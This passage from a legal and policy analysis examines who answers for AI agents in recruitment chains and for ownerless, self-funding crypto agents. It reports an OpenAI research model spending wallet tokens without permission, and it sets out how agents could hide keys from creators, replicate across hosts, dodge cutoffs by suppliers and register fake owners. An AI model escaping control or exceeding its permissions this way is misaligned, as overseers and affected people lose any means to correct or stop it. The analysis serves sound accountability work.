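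The GDPR model depends on people having time to read and object, and an agent that finds a new partner in two seconds doesn't give them that time. The agency would have to limit its agent to companies already under contract. That gives up some of A2A's flexibility, but the three finalists can probably wait while a person approves a new supplier.

If the background-check company searches its own database and decides how to assess people, it is likely a controller in its own right rather than a processor, and Article 28 would not govern its relationship with the agency. Some of the companies that most need oversight could therefore fall outside the chain of written duties.

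### Whether a called agent is a supplied component

Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party, including the model supplier, that supplies "an AI system, tools, services, components, or processes" used or integrated in the system. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

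Because the list in Article 25(4) includes whole AI systems, it can cover the background-check agent when that agent is supplied for use in another system, even though it is a separate system. The agent may also be high-risk itself if it evaluates candidates, for example by scoring their honesty. An agent that only retrieves a document is more likely to qualify for the Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks.

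Whether a written agreement is compulsory depends on who made the connection:

- If the company that sells the screening agent built in the background-check service, that company and the background-check company need an agreement.
- If the agency connected its own background-check account, Article 25(4) probably doesn't apply, because the agency is a deployer. It would have to ask for the same information in an ordinary contract.
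- If the agent found the service by itself during a search, the service is arguably "used" in a high-risk system, but its owner may not know that the system's provider exists.

The last case is hard to reconcile with how the Act expects providers to prepare. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's basic compliance task is to make an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A provider can't list a connection that the agent will make next month. But it could stop the agent from calling unapproved services for recruitment, which would make the inventory possible and the written agreements practical.

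Even where the article applies, it entitles the provider to help with compliance but doesn't expressly give the recruiter a way to stop the other company's agent. The Commission's AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that such contracts will produce the information and technical cooperation that agents require. They also point out that many tool developers are neither model nor system providers under the Act, so the Act reaches them mainly through contracts.

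### The "many hands" argument

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the "many hands" problem of split responsibility to computing in 1996. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that interacting agents make the problem worse, because no single company can obtain the information about the whole network needed to manage the risks. They suggest that the AI Office or another central body could start by pooling what companies already report under the Act.

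One reply is that the law has long dealt with divided work. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, if several companies are responsible for damage from the same processing, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can then recover the others' shares. The finalist wouldn't have to prove which company turned a weak match into a firm one. This liability also gives every company a financial reason to choose its partners carefully.

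Joint liability is a good way to decide who pays, but it is less helpful for ensuring oversight while the agents are running. When three companies share responsibility, each may assume that another is watching. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a related danger, that a company will put a person in the chain who has no real control and is there mainly to take the blame.

Construction law handles this better because it assigns coordination as well as liability. In Great Britain, the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 require a client to appoint a principal contractor when a project involves more than one contractor. The principal contractor must plan, manage, monitor and coordinate the construction phase, while each contractor remains responsible for its own work. A similar rule for agents would require the childcare agency to name one company to coordinate the whole background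 check. That company would keep a list of everyone involved, receive reports of problems and have a contractual right to stop any part of the work.

The comparison is limited because a site manager can see who is on the site, and contractors usually arrive days after they are hired, while an agent can start work milliseconds after another agent calls it. A coordinator for agents would need the approved list of companies and permissions that expire, or it would be responsible for work it couldn't find.

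Under the construction rules, when a family has building work done on its own home, the client's duties normally pass to the contractor, or to the principal contractor if there is more than one. A similar rule for agents would relieve the parent of coordination duties and give them to the agent provider, the company most likely to know which other agents were called and to be able to withdraw their permissions.

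## Agents with no identifiable owner or deployer

A company that coordinates a chain of agents needs someone to contact about each one. An ownerless agent has no such contact, because nobody can identify its owner, operator or deployer. Suppose such an agent matches nannies with families for a small fee in cryptocurrency. It reads public profiles, ranks the nannies and warns families about those it rates as unreliable. One nanny discovers that it has confused her with somebody else, and she looks for a person who can correct or stop it.

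### Four reasons why nobody answers

An agent with no identifiable owner may still have one who is hiding. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, notes that a creator might make an agent untraceable to avoid tax or liability for accidents. Such an owner can still watch and stop the agent, so the problem is finding them.

The owner may instead have died, lost the password or lost interest, leaving the agent abandoned. An abandoned agent on a rented server usually stops when the bill goes unpaid, but one that earns its own money may keep running. Blockchains, the shared records of cryptocurrency payments that many independent computers keep, don't show that an agent has been abandoned. Hu and Fangting (2026) point out in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that a dead owner's account looks the same as a sleeping owner's.

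The members of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) may also share control of an agent. They hold tokens and vote on how to run the DAO's software and spend its funds. They can stop the agent if enough of them vote, although many never do.

Finally, the agent may hold its own funds and keys in a way that prevents its creator from recalling it. Outsiders can't easily tell such an agent from one with a hidden owner, who has a strong incentive to claim to have given up control.

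An agent that disobeys can still have an identifiable owner. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how an OpenAI research model spent test tokens from a wallet without permission in June 2026. OpenAI was still the model's operator and disclosed the incident itself.

### How an agent can keep its own keys

Anyone who has a cryptocurrency wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend what is in the wallet. No bank checks the key holder's identity, so a program can hold the key as easily as a person can. Having a wallet doesn't by itself make an agent independent of its operator. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a wallet lets an agent pay without human approval, but the operator can still shut down the computers the agent runs on.

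To shut the creator out, the agent's program can run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The program generates its key there and uses it to sign payments. Another method uses a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain. Oasis' *Decentralized Key Management* describes a product in which the contract stores the key in encrypted form and sealed hardware decrypts it only to sign a transaction. Nobody can alter or withdraw the contract if its author left no way to change it.

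A smart contract can hold money and apply fixed rules, but running a large language model on a blockchain would be far too expensive, because so many computers repeat each step. The agent therefore needs a model and a computer elsewhere, and must pay for both. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, list model services that take cryptocurrency and describe cloud services that are starting to. In their account, an agent can support itself when its expected revenue over some period, E[R], covers its costs:

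E[R] ≥ model use + tools + cloud computing + transaction fees + failed attempts

Suppose the matching agent earns $40 a day. It spends $18 on the model, $5 on tools, $6 on a server, $1 on fees and $4 on failed attempts, which leaves $6. After 100 days it has saved $600. If the model provider then cuts it off, it might switch to a weaker model that costs $10 a day, but earn only $25. With its other costs unchanged, it would lose $1 a day. Its savings could therefore keep it running for 600 days after it lost its original supplier, unless someone also froze them.

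Sealed hardware prevents a machine's owner from reading the agent's key, but the owner can still unplug the machine. Qu and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent that pays its own costs on one host, which the host can stop, from one that copies itself to other hosts. The copying agent survives if it starts new copies faster than old ones are removed. For example, if it starts 12 copies a day and hosts remove ten, the number of copies grows by two a day. If hosts begin checking customers' identities and the agent can start only eight a day, the number falls.

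Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no fully independent agent yet existed. Allen and colleagues cite research in which models could copy themselves on one machine but could not complete the whole process on outside infrastructure, partly because they struggled with identity checks. These limits may not last, since METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks agents can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

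### Who kept control of the best-known examples

The New Zealand artist and researcher Andy Ayrey created the chatbot Truth Terminal in 2024. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he adapted an open Llama model and gave it limited autonomy to post on X. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, credit the chatbot with independently obtaining $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Supporters then launched a related token that peaked at a valuation of $1 billion.

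ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reports Ayrey's statement that he managed the chatbot's wallet and would not adjust its token holdings until a transparent process was in place. He later set up a foundation to manage the wallet and intellectual property, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*. The chatbot's posts attracted a lot of money, but Ayrey and then the foundation controlled that money, and anyone with a complaint knew whom to contact.

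Freysa began in November 2024 as a game in which people paid to send messages to an agent guarding a prize fund. Alea Research reports that 481 attempts failed before one player convinced the agent that its function for sending money was for receiving money. The agent paid out 13.19 ether, about $50,000. Tricking the agent was the aim of the game, but a human approver might have stopped the payment.

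Plisio, a cryptocurrency payments company, claims in *Freysa AI Explained* that the people who deployed Freysa can't override its wallet. But according to onchainlu's *Freysa*, the keys are in secure enclaves on Amazon's servers, and committee members periodically propose updates to the system. So even if the makers can't read the keys, Amazon could presumably switch off the servers, and the committee can influence how the agent changes. Hu and Rong themselves limit Freysa's independence to decisions about the prize fund.

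Some AI agents in 2026 are designed to fund themselves. Conway Research's *Automaton*, for example, is open-source software that the project advertises as needing no human operator. Each agent creates a wallet, buys computing power and tries to earn money. It switches to a cheaper model as its balance falls and stops when the balance reaches zero. If it earns enough, it can pay for a copy of itself.

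According to the same project page, the creator has a good deal of control over the agent. The creator writes its first instruction, has the right to audit every change to its code, and has commands for reading its logs and adding money. The agents run on Conway's own cloud service and use commercial models such as Claude and GPT, so Conway or a model provider could also cut them off. The page mentions no sealed hardware for the key, so whoever controls the machine can probably copy the key. The page explains how an agent should support itself but gives no accounts showing that one has done so for long.

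Spore.fun, launched in 2024, has the strongest case for being independent of its makers. Hu and Rong report that its agents issue their own tokens, create new agents and keep their keys in sealed hardware on a network of independently owned machines. They also report that the developers can neither read the keys nor shut the agents down. The agents still need machines, social media accounts and people willing to buy their tokens. Qu and colleagues consider most agents of this kind fragile because they depend on a single source of income, usually joke cryptocurrencies. Hu and Fangting mention that some Spore.fun agents have already died out.

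These cases are unusual even among agents with wallets. Oasis acknowledges in *The Future of Crypto x AI* that a person or group controls most agents' funds, although it sells a product meant to change that.

### Legal routes to a responsible person

The obvious person to pursue is whoever put the agent into service. If someone built the matching agent and launched it as a business, they were probably both its provider and its deployer under the AI Act. The agent is probably also high-risk, because it ranks carers for families. From December 2027, launching it without a working stop control would breach Article 14, and losing the keys later would not undo the breach. It is less clear whether a creator who has lost all control is still a deployer, because the definition requires "using" the system under their authority. Pursuing the creator also doesn't help the carer if the creator is dead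 or untraceable.

Payments may identify the person behind an agent when its launch does not. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that copies itself. Each copy can keep its earnings, share a wallet with the other copies and the developer, or pay the developer a share of its surplus. They expect the two arrangements that include the developer to appear first, because developers want to be paid. A developer who takes a cut of every matching fee leaves a record of payments and will find it harder to deny a connection to the agent.

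Profit is weaker evidence than continued involvement, since someone can buy an agent's token without having any influence over the agent. Allen and colleagues find a similar distinction in the prosecutions of Roman Storm in the United States and Alexey Pertsev in the Netherlands. Both helped develop Tornado Cash, a "mixer" that pools users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Allen and colleagues think the case against such developers depends on whether they kept a service running rather than whether they wrote the original code. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm on one count and failed to agree on two others.

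Token holders can be held responsible as a group. In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, the American derivatives regulator sued a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) that ran a trading platform. The platform's founders had handed control to token holders in 2021, and one had told the community that this would leave the founders unable to do anything when regulators asked them to comply. The regulator served the lawsuit through the DAO's website chat box and online forum. A federal court in California accepted that the regulator could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association. Nobody defended the case, and in 2023 the court imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website shut down, including by the companies that hosted it.

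The lawsuit treated people who had voted with their tokens as the association's members. Summer Mersinger, a dissenting commissioner at the regulator, objected that this would discourage people from taking part in governance. Token holders who stop voting to avoid liability no longer help control the agent.

In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Andrew Samuels sued the DAO and four of its institutional investors after losing money on tokens in Lido, which runs a service for earning rewards on ether. In November 2024 another judge of the same court allowed the claims against the DAO and three of the firms to proceed because, on the facts Samuels alleged, Lido was a general partnership and those three had taken enough part in running it to be partners. The judge dismissed the claim against the fourth firm because Samuels had not alleged that it played a comparable role. Each partner can be liable for all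 of a partnership's debts, so large investors have a strong reason to ensure that somebody competent is in charge.

Neither decision settles the law, because Ooki lost by default and the Lido ruling assumed the plaintiff's allegations were true. Both cases also involved groups that could still change the software. If the matching agent's token holders can vote only on how to divide its profits, a court could make them pay, but they would have no power to stop the agent.

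The US Treasury sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash in 2022 after North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen funds, and six users sued. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the mixer's unchangeable smart contracts were not property the Treasury could block under the sanctions statute, because nobody could own them, control them or exclude others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

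The ruling has a limited effect on AI agents because it concerned unchangeable contracts that run on a blockchain, while a comparable agent also holds money and runs on a server that somebody owns. The decision doesn't exempt the money or the server from sanctions. But the sanctions statute applies to property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and that is hard to prove for a wallet with no known owner.

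For an agent that nobody can trace, Fagan would borrow from the law on lost property and wild animals. An agent on a firm's private server would belong to the firm, which can at least turn the server off. An agent in a public cloud would belong to the first person to gain access and take control. Governments could pay bounties for capturing harmful agents that nobody wants to own. These rules would create a new owner who can answer the carer, but Fagan accepts that laws against hacking would have to change. Capturing one copy also leaves any others running.

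### What outside companies can cut off

Until someone finds the agent's owner, the closest substitutes for an overseer are the companies that supply it with services. Hosts and model providers have general powers to stop their customers. Financial companies matter more here than they do for an ordinary consumer agent.

| Company | What it can do to the matching agent | How the agent could get around it |
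| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer host | Switch off the machine, even without being able to see inside | Run copies on other hosts |
| Model provider | Refuse its requests | Use another service or an open-weight model |
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze the tokens it has saved | Hold ether or a decentralised stablecoin |
| Exchange | Refuse to turn its cryptocurrency into ordinary money, or identify the person who cashes out | Pay suppliers directly in cryptocurrency |
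| Website host or social network | Remove the page or account through which families find it | Open another one |

A stablecoin is a token designed to keep a constant value, usually one dollar. Allen and colleagues note that the two main issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so at the request of sanctions authorities. In the earlier example, a freeze would leave the agent unable to pay its next bill, even though it had 600 days of savings. The agent could avoid this by saving in ether, but would then risk a fall in ether's price.

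An agent that switches to an open-weight model no longer needs a model provider, but it still needs a machine to run the model on. The host, the model provider and the stablecoin issuer are therefore much more likely to stop an agent if they all cut it off than if only one does, though they would have to act before the agent moved its money.

Hu and Rong are more pessimistic. They argue that accountability "evaporates" through the layers of infrastructure, since each supplier has good reasons not to answer for what happens in the layer above. The operator of a sealed machine, for example, can't know what it is running. The operator could still switch the machine off, but someone would have to identify which machine it is, and the network's design may make that difficult. Stopping something that runs on the blockchain itself is harder. Hu and Fangting recall that in 2016, stopping a faulty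 contract belonging to an investment fund called The DAO took a disputed change to the whole Ethereum network.

None of these companies can judge whether the agent has confused the carer with someone else. They are likely to act on a court order or a sanctions list, but perhaps not on one person's email about a bad ranking. A stablecoin issuer can only freeze the money, not correct one entry as an overseer could. Cutting off the agent would also leave families without a service that may work well for most of them.

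### Registration and refusal of service

One proposal would require every agent to have a named human sponsor before it can operate. Hu and Fangting explore this through a fictional Ethereum standard dated 2035. It requires every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. When a register of deaths reports that the owner has died, the heir can claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new steward, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a common pool.

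Hu and Fangting then describe how their own design could fail. Thieves could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take the agents. Someone who stood to inherit a valuable agent would profit from the owner's actual death. An agent could also buy false identity documents, hire people to pass the biometric checks and register an owner who doesn't exist. This is a thought experiment that they worked through with the help of language models, but the fake owner is a serious problem for any register that checks documents and never speaks to the sponsor.

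A register could avoid needing proof of a sponsor's death by making registrations expire. If the sponsor had to confirm every 90 days that they were still responsible, and hosts stopped agents whose registration had lapsed, an abandoned agent would stop within about three months. A sponsor in hospital might temporarily lose a working agent, but that is easier to correct than a false death certificate.

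Existing registers identify agents better than they identify people. ERC-8004 is an Ethereum standard for recording agents' identities and reputations. Automaton agents register under it with a wallet as their identity, so the entry shows which wallet is acting but not who is responsible for it. Allen and colleagues add that putting a claim on a blockchain doesn't make it accurate, and that an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm. A separate Ethereum standard, ERC-7857, provides for verifiable ownership of an agent, but the recorded owner may be another anonymous wallet. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) points out that an agent's registered identity is currently attached from outside the program it runs, so someone could presumably change the program and keep the agent's good reputation.

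A register would have more effect if suppliers refused to serve unregistered agents. Qu and colleagues favour similar measures, such as watching for unusual automated purchases of computing and checking for a human at sensitive points. Identity checks by cloud companies would also add an obstacle at what has been the hardest step for models copying themselves. But Conway advertises that its cloud requires no human account, and an agent may need only one willing host in another country. Refusing service would probably stop carelessly run and abandoned agents more often than those whose makers had planned to evade it.

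Registration can also harm people with good reasons to be anonymous, such as a dissident who runs an agent to collect reports of police violence. A register that revealed sponsors' names only on a court's order would protect some of these people, but not from the courts of a repressive state. Requiring registration only for agents that hold substantial funds, copy themselves or make decisions about other people would exempt most private experiments, but not the matching agent.

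### Legal personality

Another response is to make the agent itself a legal person, as a company is. Qu and colleagues describe a limited version in which an agent could be sued and fined and would have to carry insurance or post a bond, but would not gain human rights. The carer could then sue the agent even if its creator had vanished.

The main objection to giving agents legal personality is that it would shield their creators. If an agent with a $10,000 bond causes $200,000 of losses and is the only defendant, its victims bear $190,000 while its creator keeps the earlier profits. Qu and colleagues would therefore let authorities seize the agent's funds and still hold liable anyone who materially enables or benefits from the agent. Fagan doubts that legal personality would solve the tracing problem, because an agent that could be sued might create untraceable agents to do its work and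 pass the money back.

Giving an agent legal personality also creates a defendant but not an overseer, because the agent isn't a natural person and can't oversee itself. Requiring a bond doesn't provide anyone to tell a family that the warning about a carer was wrong. A foundation like the one Ayrey set up for Truth Terminal fits the need better, because it can own the agent's assets and employ someone to answer complaints and switch the agent off. This requires no new kind of legal person, but somebody has to set up the foundation before the keys are lost.
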